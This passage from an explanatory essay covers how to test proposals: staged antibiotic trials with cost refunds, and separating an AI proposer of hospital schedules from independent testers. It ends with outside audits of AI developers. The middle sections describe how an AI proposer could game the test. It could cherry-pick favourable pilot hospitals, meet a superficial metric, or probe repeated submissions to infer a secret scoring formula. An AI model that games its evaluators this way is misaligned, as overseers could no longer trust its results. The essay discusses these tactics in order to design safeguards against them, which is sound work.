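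The simulated antibiotic cures 65% of patients, and the regulator requires at least 50%. Antibiotics are a hard case because treatment is short, prices are low and doctors save new drugs for resistant infections. The company could earn $240 million from sales. Each trial cost $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and the company could run up to four trials of up to 200 patients each.

Four full-sized trials would cost about $248 million, so a company that needed all four would lose money even if it won approval. With society's benefit set at $2 billion, the best refund was 10.8% of the costs, or about $27 million after four full trials. That would turn the loss into a profit of about $18 million. The refund made the company about 22% less likely to give up and raised the net benefit to society by about 5.5%.

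Running the trials in stages made a much bigger difference. The staged procedure with refunds raised the benefit by 50% to 60% compared with a single trial of up to 800 patients, and by more than 35% compared with a single trial that the regulator also subsidised. A company that can stop after a bad first result risks less money by starting.

The simulated antibiotic was a good one, and the calculation counts every approval as a benefit, so the gains come from getting a good drug approved more often. The calculation accounts for harm from bad drugs only through the 5% limit on their chance of approval. In this example, that limit is enough to deter a company that knows its drug doesn't meet the standard, because a 5% chance of sales and a refund is worth about $13 million, much less than even the smallest trial costs. The limit might not be enough if trials were as cheap as short hospital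 pilots, but then there would be little reason to subsidise them.

Artola Velasco and colleagues assume that the regulator sees every result. Hiding a failed trial would inflate the score, as it does with any e-value, so the procedure depends on registration or direct access to the data. Refunding the sponsor only after approval gives it another reason to want a favourable result. A regulator worried about gaming could instead refund part of the cost of every properly reported trial, including failed ones, but it would then pay for more trials of bad products.

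### Separating the proposer from the tester

None of these statistical methods can correct for a pilot that measures the wrong thing. The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the AI proposer design the test, while letting the proposer design the schedule.

In the hospital example, the proposer would submit the complete schedule, and the health authority would save a copy that nobody could change. Once the copy was saved, a separate team would choose the endpoints and draw the two pilot hospitals by lot. Forty hospitals make 780 possible pairs, so a proposer that had searched past records for the most favorable pair would have little chance of getting it. If the team measured time to treatment, deaths and transfers to other hospitals, the schedule with a greeter at the door would fail.

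The authority has to tell the proposer the goal, which is to treat patients sooner without harming them, but it can keep the exact formula secret. A drug company can fairly ask for an agreed endpoint before it spends $50 million on a trial, but an AI system that has invested nothing has no such claim. The proposer will still be able to infer the formula if it can submit one schedule after another and study the results, so the authority would have to limit the number of attempts or change some of the measures each time. The testers also shouldn't rely on the same model as the proposer, because they could share its blind spots.

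Separation works only if the testers don't need to please the party they are testing. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment that changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings.

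Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The plants were assigned to the new rules at random, so this is stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparisons of registered trials. The researchers made all the changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a new hospital schedule is safe.

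### Outside audit of AI developers

When the product under review is the AI model itself, its developer is the sponsor, and separation means letting outsiders test the model. The main laws only partly require this. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself in some circumstances, or appoint independent experts to do so, but it doesn't require every developer to pass an outside audit before release.

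A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans. They must also say to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they can comply by reporting that they used none.

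Under most voluntary arrangements, the developer decides who may test the model, what they can see and sometimes what they may publish. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for its next job is somewhat like the Gujarat auditors before the experiment, although a nonprofit that takes no fee has less to lose by reporting bad news. AI evaluators could also be randomly assigned and centrally paid, but few organisations have the skills to test a frontier model, so a regulator might have only a handful to draw from.
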